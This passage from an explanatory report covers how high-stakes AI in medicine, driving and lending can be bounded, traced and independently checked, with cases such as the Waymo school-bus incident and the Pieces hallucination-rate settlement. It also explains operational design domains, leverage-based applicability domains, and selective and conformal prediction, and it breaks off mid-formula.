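# Trustworthy AI in medicine, transport and finance: limits of applicability, traceable errors and independent verification

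## What it means for high-stakes AI to be bounded, traceable and independently checkable

High-stakes AI is software whose errors can injure people or deprive them of something they had a right to. It includes programs that read X-rays or draft a doctor's notes, automated driving systems that carry passengers without a human driver, and the models banks use to decide who gets a loan. Some of these products are trained to do one job, using data collected for that job. Others are built on a general-purpose model, usually a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text), which a company adapts to its own task.

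Reading the code of a high-stakes AI system reveals little about its safety, because the system learned most of its behaviour from data. Regulators, hospitals and courts therefore ask for other evidence.

A system is bounded when its maker has stated its boundary of applicability, meaning the inputs, users and conditions for which the maker claims a given performance. It is traceable when people can reconstruct what it did and connect the outcome to the inputs, components, data and people that contributed to it. It is independently checkable when someone who neither made nor bought it can test the safety claim and reach their own conclusion. The examples below are invented but typical.

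| | Medicine | Driving | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The label of a mammogram reader limits it to women over 40 and to scanners from two named manufacturers. | A driverless taxi accepts trips only inside one mapped city and pulls over in heavy snow. | A credit model scores salaried applicants and passes the self-employed to a loan officer. |
| Traceable | After a missed tumour, the hospital can find the image, the software version and the radiologist who signed the report. | After a crash, investigators can replay what the sensors registered and when the software braked. | After a complaint, the bank can find the data, model version and cut-off score behind the refusal. |
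| Independently checkable | A hospital with no part in the development runs the reader on its own patients. | A safety agency compares the company's crash count with police records. | A bank supervisor compares the model's predicted defaults with the actual ones. |

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, with links back to design choices, data and responsible parties. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) adds that an investigator should be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. A log file alone is not enough for this. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, notes that engineering standards define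 traceability ambitiously, one of them as the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing". But none of the record-keeping tools it examined decides whether that reason was a good one, so even with a complete record, a person still has to judge.

### The three requirements as one claim

The requirements fit into a single sentence, with blanks for the maker to fill in:

A high-stakes AI system is bounded if there is evidence that, under specified conditions, a given kind of failure occurs at no more than a stated rate. It is independently checkable if a specified independent party can repeat the check of that rate, and traceable if its records let investigators trace a failure.

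The first part can be written as Pr(F | D) ≤ r, meaning that the probability of a failure F, given that the system is working inside D, is no higher than r. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) contains the most similar published template. It starts from the operational design domain, which in automated driving means the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. It then adds restrictions on use, metrics, and an estimate of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards.

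The completed sentence for an imaginary note-drafting product might read as follows. In adult primary-care visits held in English (D), the draft omits or misstates a drug or an abnormal test result (F) in at most 1 note in 2,000 (r). Two physicians compared 20,000 drafts with recordings of the visits and found four such errors, or 1 in 5,000 notes (E). Any hospital can repeat the comparison on its own visits (V), and the system stores the recording, the software version, the draft and the clinician's edits (R). The maker claims a higher error rate than the physicians observed to allow for chance.

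Real claims are often much less well supported. Pieces Technologies sells hospitals a product that summarises patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes, and at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying it with real-time patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is false or misleading output. The Texas attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and announced a settlement in September 2024. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) reports that Pieces denied any violation and paid no penalty, but must disclose what such figures mean and how it calculated them if it advertises them again. The law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate them. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes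 AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that the company stood by its number.

The advertised figure gives r and very little else. A reader cannot tell from it what makes a hallucination severe, or whether the 100,000 are notes, sentences or patients. It also doesn't show which hospitals and kinds of patient the company counted, or who did the counting. The attorney general and the company could disagree about whether the number was true partly because no one can tell from the number alone what would make it false. The settlement's two remedies correspond closely to the missing F, E and V.

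Leaving out D causes a different problem, because a failure rate is an average over a mix of cases, and that mix can change while the software stays the same. Suppose a chest X-ray program errs on 1% of adults and 20% of children. In a hospital where 5% of the patients are children, its overall error rate is 1.95%. In a hospital where half are children, it is 10.5%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer at the second hospital who sees only the first figure will be badly misled.

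*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every AI developer write down an operational design domain, covering the place of use, the users, the data sources and the task. The system should also act on it. When an input has few or no counterparts in the training data, the system should warn the user that its answer has little statistical support, or decline to answer. Defining the domain is harder for a general-purpose model, because its developer built it for many tasks and no single domain describes them. The company that turns the model into a mortgage adviser or a clinical assistant has to define the domain for that product.

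Missing records become a problem only after something has gone wrong. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. Months after the launch, a customer complains that the chatbot steered them to a mortgage that underwriters later judged unsuitable for their income. To find out why, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running that day, with which instructions and settings, who had approved it, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. In many current deployments, that information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads. The bank therefore cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model, a setting or an approval, and does not know what to fix.

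A case from Austin, Texas, shows how much a good record can change the understanding of an incident. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up students with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had been the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and no crash occurred.

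Investigators can see from the stored question and answer that a person took part in the error. Without that record, it would look as if the car had simply failed to notice a bus. The bus also had external cameras, a source of evidence outside Waymo's control. The record so far establishes a sequence of events but leaves several possible causes: the agent's mistake, the picture the agent had to work from, or a design that lets one remote answer release a stopped car. In March the NTSB was still determining the probable cause. The incident happened in daylight, in clear weather and on a dry road, so nothing in the report suggests that the car had left its operating conditions. A boundary limits where failures count against the claim, but it does not prevent failures within those limits. Waymo had notified regulators a month earlier of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

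### Basic terms for reading the evidence

Developers fit a model to training data and then evaluate it on held-back test data, because a model can score well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything that applies to new ones. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists overlap between training and test samples among the common pitfalls in evaluating models. It also mentions mathematically identical metrics that different teams have coded differently, so two published scores may not be comparable.

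Even a clean test covers only the kind of data it draws on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it encounters in use. It can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or a city rebuilds its junctions. In finance, the change can be abrupt. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues single out economic data as a field where a structural break can make the training data untrustworthy, and they want systems to detect such breaks. A credit model trained on years of low interest rates may rank borrowers badly once rates rise, even though its code has not changed.

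Many systems also attach a confidence to each answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. If a well-calibrated credit model gives 1,000 applicants a 5% chance of default, about 50 of them will default. Calibration is not enough on its own, since a model that assigned every applicant the average default rate would be well calibrated but useless for choosing among them. When the stated confidence is accurate, though, a system can use it to identify doubtful cases and send them to a person.

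Engineers use "verification" for checking that a product meets its specification and "validation" for checking that a product that meets its specification does what people need. A driving system might pass every braking test its designers wrote and still handle school buses poorly because no one wrote a test for them. Usage varies between fields. In machine learning, "validation data" often means data used to tune a model during development, whereas "external validation", a term common in medicine, means testing a model on data from places or times not used to build it. "Third-party verification" is a looser term for any check by an independent body.

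The terms first, second and third party come from product assurance. The first party is the maker, the second is the buyer or user, and the third is independent of both. The hallucination rate that Pieces computed for itself is a first-party figure. A hospital that measured the rate on its own notes would supply second-party evidence, and an auditor with no stake in the sale would supply third-party evidence. A second-party check can be more informative than a third-party check for the hospital that runs it, because it is based on that hospital's patients, but it is less useful to everyone else unless the hospital publishes the results.

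### Where the requirements came from

All of these demands began outside AI. Chemists who predict a compound's toxicity from its structure have long stated an applicability domain, the range of compounds for which their model is fit to predict. Aviation made accident recorders standard equipment, and at banks, staff who did not build a model validate it before the bank relies on it.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI brought similar ideas together in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, presented on 8 April 2019. The group called for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and listed seven requirements, ranging from human oversight to environmental well-being. The guidelines address boundaries through a duty to inform people of a system's capabilities and limitations. They place traceability under transparency, and auditability, which means that algorithms, data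 and design processes can be assessed, under accountability. The checklist that followed in July 2020 was a self-assessment that developers could complete without outside review. Independent checking therefore remained the least developed of the three ideas until the EU's AI Act wrote some of it into law.

### Should anyone trust an AI system?

The phrase "trustworthy AI" had critics from the start. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), a United Nations University essay, Joanna Bryson argued that no one can trust AI and that no one should need to. She describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do, and software is not a peer. She considers trust unnecessary because engineers can build AI for accountability, so that "we can know how likely it is to perform the task assigned". Bryson rejects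 the objection that AI is too complex for this, because societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although human brains are far more inscrutable than anything people deliberately build. Societies do this by keeping records of who did what and why. She argues that organisations developing software should keep such records too, and should be liable for damage unless they can prove due diligence. In her view, the system itself must never bear the blame, because an AI "legal person" would be a perfect shell company, and legal penalties work on beings that suffer from losing liberty or property.

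Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) recounts that Thomas Metzinger dismissed the term "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense and accused the EU guidelines of using it for ethics washing. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the objection to decades of work on trust between people, and *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) explains that work in a clinical context. Annette Baier, for example, held that trusting someone means relying on their good will and not just on their dependable habits. A patient may rely on an infusion pump every night, but neither the pump nor a diagnostic program has good will towards anyone.

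Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness "is a property and not an attitude", according to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025). *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) notes that people can trust systems that do not deserve it and withhold trust from systems that do. A survey of doctors' confidence in a program is therefore weak evidence of whether the program is trustworthy. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) also treats trustworthiness as a property, defining it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two bodies' joint committee for information technology, chose that wording after issuing two calls for contributions and looking for what the submissions had in common.

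Under that definition, Bryson and the standards differ little in practice. Both call for a known probability of success at a stated task and evidence that others can examine. Bryson is more demanding about liability, which the ISO/IEC wording does not mention, and more optimistic about records. In the 2018 essay, Bryson wrote that after every fatality involving a driverless car, the world had known within a week what the car perceived and why it acted as it did. The Austin incident was far less serious, but its probable cause had still not been determined seven weeks later.

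Some defenders of the term want more than demonstrated performance. *Keep Trusting* argues that a purely evidence-based account of trust can hardly distinguish a trustworthy system from a merely reliable one, and that the difference lies in the values that go into its design and use. In the template, those values enter through the choice of F. A lender naturally counts a default as a failure, while an applicant counts the refusal of someone who would have repaid. Mehrotra and colleagues, who reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, found trustworthiness to be a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. In lending, the lender usually has that power and most of the data, which show who defaulted but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

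## Stating the boundary: intended use, operating conditions and model scope

A system's limits of applicability must be written down before anyone relies on it, because a maker who sets them afterwards can place every failure outside them. Chemical regulators adopted this rule in November 2004, when OECD member countries agreed on principles for models that predict a compound's properties, such as its toxicity to fish, from its molecular structure. The OECD (2004) asks for a defined endpoint (the property that the model predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, "a defined domain of applicability", suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an interpretation in terms of chemical mechanisms. The notes to the principles explain that the domain is needed because such models simplify chemistry, so each one gives reliable predictions only for some structures, properties and mechanisms.

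### Computing a boundary from the training data

The simplest boundary is a range. The OECD's (2007) guidance on applying the principles describes a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight, using measurements for ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the model's domain because it belongs to the same chemical family and its weight falls between those of two measured compounds. Methanol is lighter than all the measured compounds and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

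Most models use several descriptors, which are numerical properties of a molecule, and separate ranges then work less well. A compound's weight and fat solubility may each be ordinary while the combination is unlike anything in the training data. Leverage takes combinations into account. It measures how far a compound lies from the centre of the training data, relative to how those data spread:

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x

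X is a table with one row for each training compound and one column for each fitted parameter. The columns hold the descriptors, plus a column of ones for the model's constant. x is the same list of numbers for the new compound, and the prime mark means that rows and columns are swapped. The leverages of the n training compounds add up to p, the number of fitted parameters, so their average is p/n. The usual warning value is three times that average, or 3p/n.

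A model with 120 training compounds, five descriptors and a constant has six fitted parameters, so its average leverage is 6/120 = 0.05 and the limit is three times that, or 0.15. A new compound with a leverage of 0.22 lies outside the model's applicability domain.

A leverage of 0.22 is a limited guide to the prediction's reliability. If the model's equation holds everywhere, the typical prediction error grows with √(1 + h), where h is the leverage, so it is only about 8% larger at 0.22 than at 0.05. The greater danger is that the equation stops holding where chemists have few measurements. Leverage cannot detect this, because it is calculated from the descriptors alone, without the measured toxicities.

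The limit is also a convention. Way2Drug, a website for predicting the properties of drug-like compounds, by default sets it at the 99th percentile of the training compounds' leverages, which leaves about 1% of them outside. In one of the OECD's examples, a fish-toxicity model with 86 training chemicals, the 3p/n rule excludes six of the training chemicals (7%) and two of the eight test chemicals. The rule is useless for the alcohols, because five compounds and two fitted parameters give a limit of 1.2, and both methanol, with a leverage of 0.87, and octanol, with 0.95, pass. A statement that a compound is "within the domain" therefore means little without the method and the limit.

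A model can make a bad prediction even for a compound near the centre. Esters, for example, usually act on fish as mild narcotics, but adding a halogen atom at a certain position makes an ester much more toxic, because it then reacts with large molecules in the animal's body. If no training compound had that feature, the descriptors may not show that the prediction is unreliable. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore has assessors check each prediction as well as the model. It treats compounds near the edge as a grey area, where the acceptable uncertainty depends on the decision the regulator has to make.

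### Boundaries in words

Makers of cars, medical devices and credit models mostly state their products' boundaries in words. SAE International's engineering standard for automated driving, *J3016* (2021), lists conditions that an operational design domain (ODD) can specify, including weather, time of day, place, traffic and road features. One of its examples is a vehicle that works only on a single military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

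ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard numbered 34503, provides a vocabulary for writing an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery (whatever stays in place, such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). The standard calls for objective limits. If a system can handle only light rain, its developer should write "less than 2.5 mm per hour". Limits can also depend on one another, as when a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h on a dry day but only 40 km/h in rain. A short ODD for an imaginary robotaxi might look like this:

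| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A mapped zone of 60 km² in one city | The port, and all streets beyond the zone |
| Roads | Streets with a limit of 50 km/h or less | Motorways, level crossings, roadworks without marked lanes |
| Weather | Dry, or rain below 2.5 mm per hour | Heavier rain lasting over 2 minutes, snow, standing water deeper than 5 cm |
| Light | Daylight, or night with street lighting | Unlit streets at night |
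| Speed | Up to 50 km/h when dry, 35 km/h in rain | Anything faster |
| Traffic | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians | Processions, traffic under police direction |

Published ODDs are often shorter and vaguer. California's motor vehicle regulator, the DMV (2026), allows WeRide to operate in San Jose and Santa Clara in the daytime, at up to 50 mph, in clear or cloudy weather and in light rain. Its permit list gives no figure for light rain. Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that its intended ODD includes all speed limits and every type of road accessible for ride-hailing and deliveries.

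The California DMV (2025) proposed rules that would require manufacturers to certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the disclosed ODD. This is a much stronger commitment than describing the ODD, and it works only if the vehicle can detect at run time when it has reached the limit. International rules do not yet include a shared vocabulary for ODDs. The United Nations working group on automated driving put an ODD taxonomy on its list of future topics in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

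A medical device's written boundary consists of its intended use, which states its general purpose, and its indications for use, which name the condition and the patients for whom the maker offers it. IDx-DR, a program that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Its indications covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and named a single model of camera. A photograph from another camera was outside the boundary even if the program would have returned a result. The indications mainly restrict what the maker may claim, and doctors in the United States may generally use a device for other patients if they judge it appropriate.

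Banks write a statement of purpose and limitations for each model as part of the model-risk practice that US supervisors address in their guidance letter SR 26-2. An invented statement might read, "This model ranks salaried applicants for personal loans of up to $30,000 by their risk of default within 12 months. Do not use it for mortgages, for business loans or to set loss reserves." The statement rules out setting loss reserves even for these applicants because a model can rank them correctly while underestimating how many will default. That error does little harm to approvals but leaves the reserves too small.

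The EU's AI Act is more general. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 13 will require providers to give instructions for use to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people and the input data it needs. This covers much of the template Pr(F | D) ≤ r, including the conditions D and the rate r. But Article 13 sets no minimum accuracy or required level of detail, so a lenient reader could accept "adequate lighting" where ISO 34503 would call for a measurement.

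### What written boundaries miss

A list of operating conditions includes only those the developer thought of. According to the ISO standard, no practical operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything a vehicle may meet. By default, if a developer includes a zone, everything in it counts as inside the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it. This rule sensibly makes developers responsible for conditions they forgot, but it doesn't improve safety, because developers don't test for conditions they haven't thought of.

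Flooding in San Francisco showed how unclear an operating boundary can be in practice. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars could not navigate flooded streets during a storm on 18 November and caused traffic jams. The road and speed entries in Waymo's ODD statement do not settle whether a flooded street still counts as an accessible road. After the cars got stuck, the company in effect narrowed the boundary manually by suspending its Bay Area service that day because of heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). A week earlier, the state regulator had narrowed the boundary by restricting freeway driving, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

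Longer lists of conditions are of limited help. Twenty conditions with three possible values each give about 3.5 billion combinations, far more than any developer can test separately, and each combination still includes countless different street scenes. Medical images have the same problem. An X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of a million numbers, while a label may mention the patient's age, the body part and the scanner. Leverage can't be computed from the raw pixels when they outnumber the training images, because the matrix X′X then has no inverse. The developer has to choose a smaller set of features, and the boundary then depends on that choice. Draft guidance for the UN's driving rules lists four ways to judge how much of an ODD the tests have covered: operating environment, driving behaviours, types of scenario and traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of them is enough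 alone.

Use also drifts beyond a product's stated scope. Suppose a hospital buys a product designed to draft notes in English for adult primary care. The emergency department hears that it saves time and starts using it, and then a clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients does too, perhaps without anyone rereading the instructions. The maker's claim is still true, but it covers a shrinking share of the notes.

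University of York guidance on assuring autonomous systems tells developers to define the operating conditions, show that the vehicle is safe within them, and restrict them further if they cannot. This is sound engineering, but makers also have an incentive to exclude difficult cases, because doing so can improve almost any error rate. The OECD's 2023 framework notes that a narrower domain generally brings better measured performance. A hospital comparing two products should therefore ask what share of its patients falls within each product's boundary. An error rate of 1 in 2,000 that applies to 40% of patients may be less useful to the hospital than a rate of 1 in 1,000 that applies to 95%.

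### Models built for no particular task

The OECD's first principle calls for a defined endpoint, and a general-purpose large language model has none, so the problem arises before anyone can ask about its domain. Chemists can find out where a toxicity model predicts its endpoint reliably, but a language model can draft a letter, convert a dose or explain a mortgage, and failure means something different in each case. Unless F is defined, no one can state a failure rate or the conditions under which it holds.

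A language model's training data do not provide a boundary for its use, because they include so much text that almost any request resembles something in them. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the data, so they cannot measure how close the resemblance is. A language model also accepts any text as input, whereas a system that reads mammograms at least requires a mammogram.

A general-purpose model's abilities are uneven across tasks that look alike to a person, so resemblance between tasks is a poor guide to how well it will perform. The chemist's domain rests on the assumption that similar compounds behave similarly, and the halogenated esters are an exception. With language models, such exceptions are common enough to undermine the assumption. A model may summarise a ten-page discharge letter correctly and then confuse two dates in a much shorter one. It may answer a question about a drug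 interaction correctly but get it wrong when a nurse words it differently. People tend to assume that whoever can do a harder task can do an easier one. This is usually true of colleagues, but a language model's good answers to one kind of question are weak evidence that it will answer a similar kind well. A new version can also improve at most tasks and get worse at a few, which changes the limits of reliable use even if nobody has updated the stated scope.

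One can reasonably argue that limits need to be stated only for the whole product, not for the model inside it, because patients and borrowers deal with the product. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), written by researchers at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, takes this whole-system view. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The York researchers apply the same approach whether the system's AI is narrow or general-purpose.

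The reply works well when the product accepts few kinds of input and someone can check its output. For example, a company might adapt a language model to plan voyages for ships without crews. The inputs are a departure port, a destination, a vessel and a set of charts. Failures, such as a route through water that is too shallow, are easy to define, and an ordinary program can check each route against the charts before the ship moves. Whether the model can write poetry or quote case law accurately is irrelevant, because the product uses it only to plan voyages.

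The use of a clinical assistant with an open text box is much harder to limit. Its maker can state that it is only for questions about adult medication, but doctors will still ask about children. Makers often add guardrails, which are filters that block requests or answers outside the intended use. The assistant and its filter can also fail together, through what safety engineers call common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats two safeguards at once. If the filter is itself a language model trained on similar data, an unusual phrasing may mislead both, so multiplying their separate failure rates would make the pair look far safer than it is. The maker has to test the two together on questions that doctors type in practice, including those outside the intended use, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the underlying model.

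## Detecting cases outside the boundary

A program can enforce some parts of a written boundary directly. If a skin-cancer program is labeled for use only in adults and with two camera models, it can read the patient's age and the camera model from the file and refuse any case outside those limits. But the file doesn't record whether a photograph shows a rare disease missing from the training data or is too blurred to classify. To catch such cases, the program has to compute a number from the image itself and compare it with a threshold.

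Selective prediction and conformal prediction are mainly for hard cases of a familiar kind, such as a mole that dermatologists would disagree about. Out-of-distribution detectors look for inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a tattoo. A system may need both kinds of method, because a model can classify a tattoo with high confidence.

### Answering only the confident cases

In selective prediction, a model answers some cases and abstains on the rest. The classic rule comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). The model estimates the probability of each possible answer and abstains if the highest is below 1 − t, where t is the largest chance of error the user will accept. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule abstains on fewer cases at the same error rate.

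The user can set t from costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes a version in which the model abstains when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of rejecting the case. If a wrong diagnosis costs 40 times as much as a specialist's second look, t is 1/40, or 2.5%, and the model should answer only if its highest probability is at least 97.5%.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, and a network's predictions with 97.5% confidence may be right only 90% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Another solution is to use the model's confidence only to rank cases, and measure the error rate on held-out labelled cases.

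Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 60 wrong, an error rate of 6%. If it abstains on the 200 it is least confident about, and these include 48 of the errors, its error rate falls to 12 in 800, or 1.5%. If the errors were spread evenly over all levels of confidence, abstaining would leave the rate at 6%. As with a narrow written boundary, the error rate means little without the share of cases answered. Researchers call this share "coverage", which means something different in conformal prediction.

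Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, devised a way to choose the threshold for a target error rate. Their algorithm sorts m labelled cases by confidence, tries a threshold and counts the n cases above it and the k errors among them. It then calculates b, the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count, by solving

Σ (n choose j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/s, summed over j from 0 to k.

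Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and s is the number of thresholds the algorithm tries, which is log₂ m rounded up. If b is below the target, the algorithm lowers the threshold so that the model answers more cases; otherwise, it raises the threshold. Each step halves the remaining search range.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check the result. When the network classified every image, it got about 6.5% wrong.

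| Target error rate | Share of test images answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.80% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.72% |

The measured error rates all met their targets, but the reported upper bounds on the error rate look too low. Geifman and El-Yaniv allowed a 0.1% chance (δ) that the true error rate exceeds the bound. At the 1% target, the network answered about 3,900 of the images used to set the threshold and got about 31 wrong. The formula gives a bound of about 1.5% from these numbers, but the paper reports 0.99%. A buyer who needs 99.9% certainty that the error rate is below 1% would have to accept fewer answers or collect more labelled images.

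The error rate also depends on how the system ranks cases by confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two measures of confidence on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with the network answering only the 60% of images ranked most confident. The error rate was 10% when they used the network's highest output as the measure. It rose to more than 20% with a more elaborate measure, which switches off random parts of the network and records how much its answer varies.

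### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration cases and an error allowance α of 10%, it works as follows:

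1. Collect 99 labelled cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores and take number (n + 1)(1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90. The 90th smallest score is the threshold.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer and keep those at or below the threshold.

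If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model rates a photograph 93% likely to be melanoma, the set contains only melanoma. If it rates a photograph 48% likely to be melanoma and 37% likely to be a harmless mole, the set contains both, and the clinic can send the photograph to a dermatologist.

The guarantee follows from counting. Together with the new case there are 100 scores, and as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains, the new case is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer. In general,

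1 − α ≤ Pr(the set contains the correct answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

if no two scores are equal. The model can be of any kind and even a poor one, although a poor model produces large and unhelpful sets.

The argument assumes that the 100 cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. Cases drawn independently from one population are exchangeable. The assumption probably fails if the calibration cases come from a summer clinic and the new patient comes from a winter flu epidemic.

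The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Across calibration sets of 99 cases, the long-run coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer) has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so coverage of 87% would not be unusual. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92%.

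High coverage, meaning that a program's output usually includes the correct result, does not guarantee accuracy when the program gives a single result. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) illustrates this with a test with two possible results. One program gives only the correct result for 80% of patients, both results for 10% and only the wrong result for 10%. Another gives both results for 90% of patients and only the wrong result for 10%. Both programs have 90% coverage, but the second is wrong whenever it gives a single result.

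A hospital that wants to act on single answers needs a guarantee about those answers. *Learn then Test* (2021) provides one by controlling the error rate among answered cases, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's method does. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) first chooses which cases to answer and then calibrates the prediction sets for those cases.

### Groups that an average hides

Suppose coverage is 92% for 95% of a hospital's patients and 52% for the other 5%. Average coverage is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%, as guaranteed. Among 10,000 patients, the smaller group has 500 members, and the set leaves out the correct diagnosis for 240 of them.

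Mehrtens and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of seven skin conditions. They trained five networks, which were right about 78% of the time, and calibrated them repeatedly on samples of 500 images. Coverage met its target overall, but it was above target for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and below it for the other six, including melanoma.

Loan defaults have a similar imbalance. If 5% of borrowers default, a model can reach 95% coverage by predicting repayment for everyone, although its coverage of defaulters is zero. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), whose target uses include credit scoring, reports 3,150 runs on 15 datasets in which one class is rare, combining seven learning algorithms, three ways of calibrating probabilities and ten random starts. Calibrating each class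 separately raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points. Since coverage cannot exceed 100%, the standard method must have averaged less than 39% for that class. However, separate calibration also gives more applicants the set "repay or default", which leaves the decision to a loan officer.

Developers can do the same for groups of patients by running the split procedure separately for each group, if each has enough cases. With a 10% allowance, a group needs at least nine calibration cases. With only eight, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the only valid set contains every possible answer.

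Even groups above that minimum can be too small for a stable result. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. Coverage was too low in 44% of high-risk subgroups when the researchers calibrated on everyone together, and in 71% when they used simple group-wise calibration. For one rare group, the prediction range shrank to a fifth of its usual width and missed the group's outcomes. In hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that other methods, designed to improve coverage for disadvantaged groups, often did so with much larger, less informative prediction sets.

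Dividing patients into ever smaller groups cannot produce a guarantee for each individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that, without assumptions about the data, such a guarantee requires prediction sets too large to be useful. A maker can promise 90% coverage for women over 70 if the calibration data include enough of them, but not for every possible combination of age, history and scan.

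### When the data change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applies. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in microscope images of tissue from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. When they tested the networks on images from two other clinics, coverage fell below its target. Coverage also missed its target on images from the original clinics when the researchers changed the proportion that showed tumours. That proportion could change at a hospital without new equipment, for example if it became a referral centre for cancer.

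Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the coverage, but this may be harder to achieve in a hospital. The images were small patches cut from only 50 slides, so the calibration and test patches probably came from many of the same slides. A hospital would use the model on slides from new patients.

Weighting can replace new calibration data if the developer knows how the mix of cases has changed. Each calibration case gets the weight

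w(x) = (frequency of such cases now) / (frequency in the calibration data),

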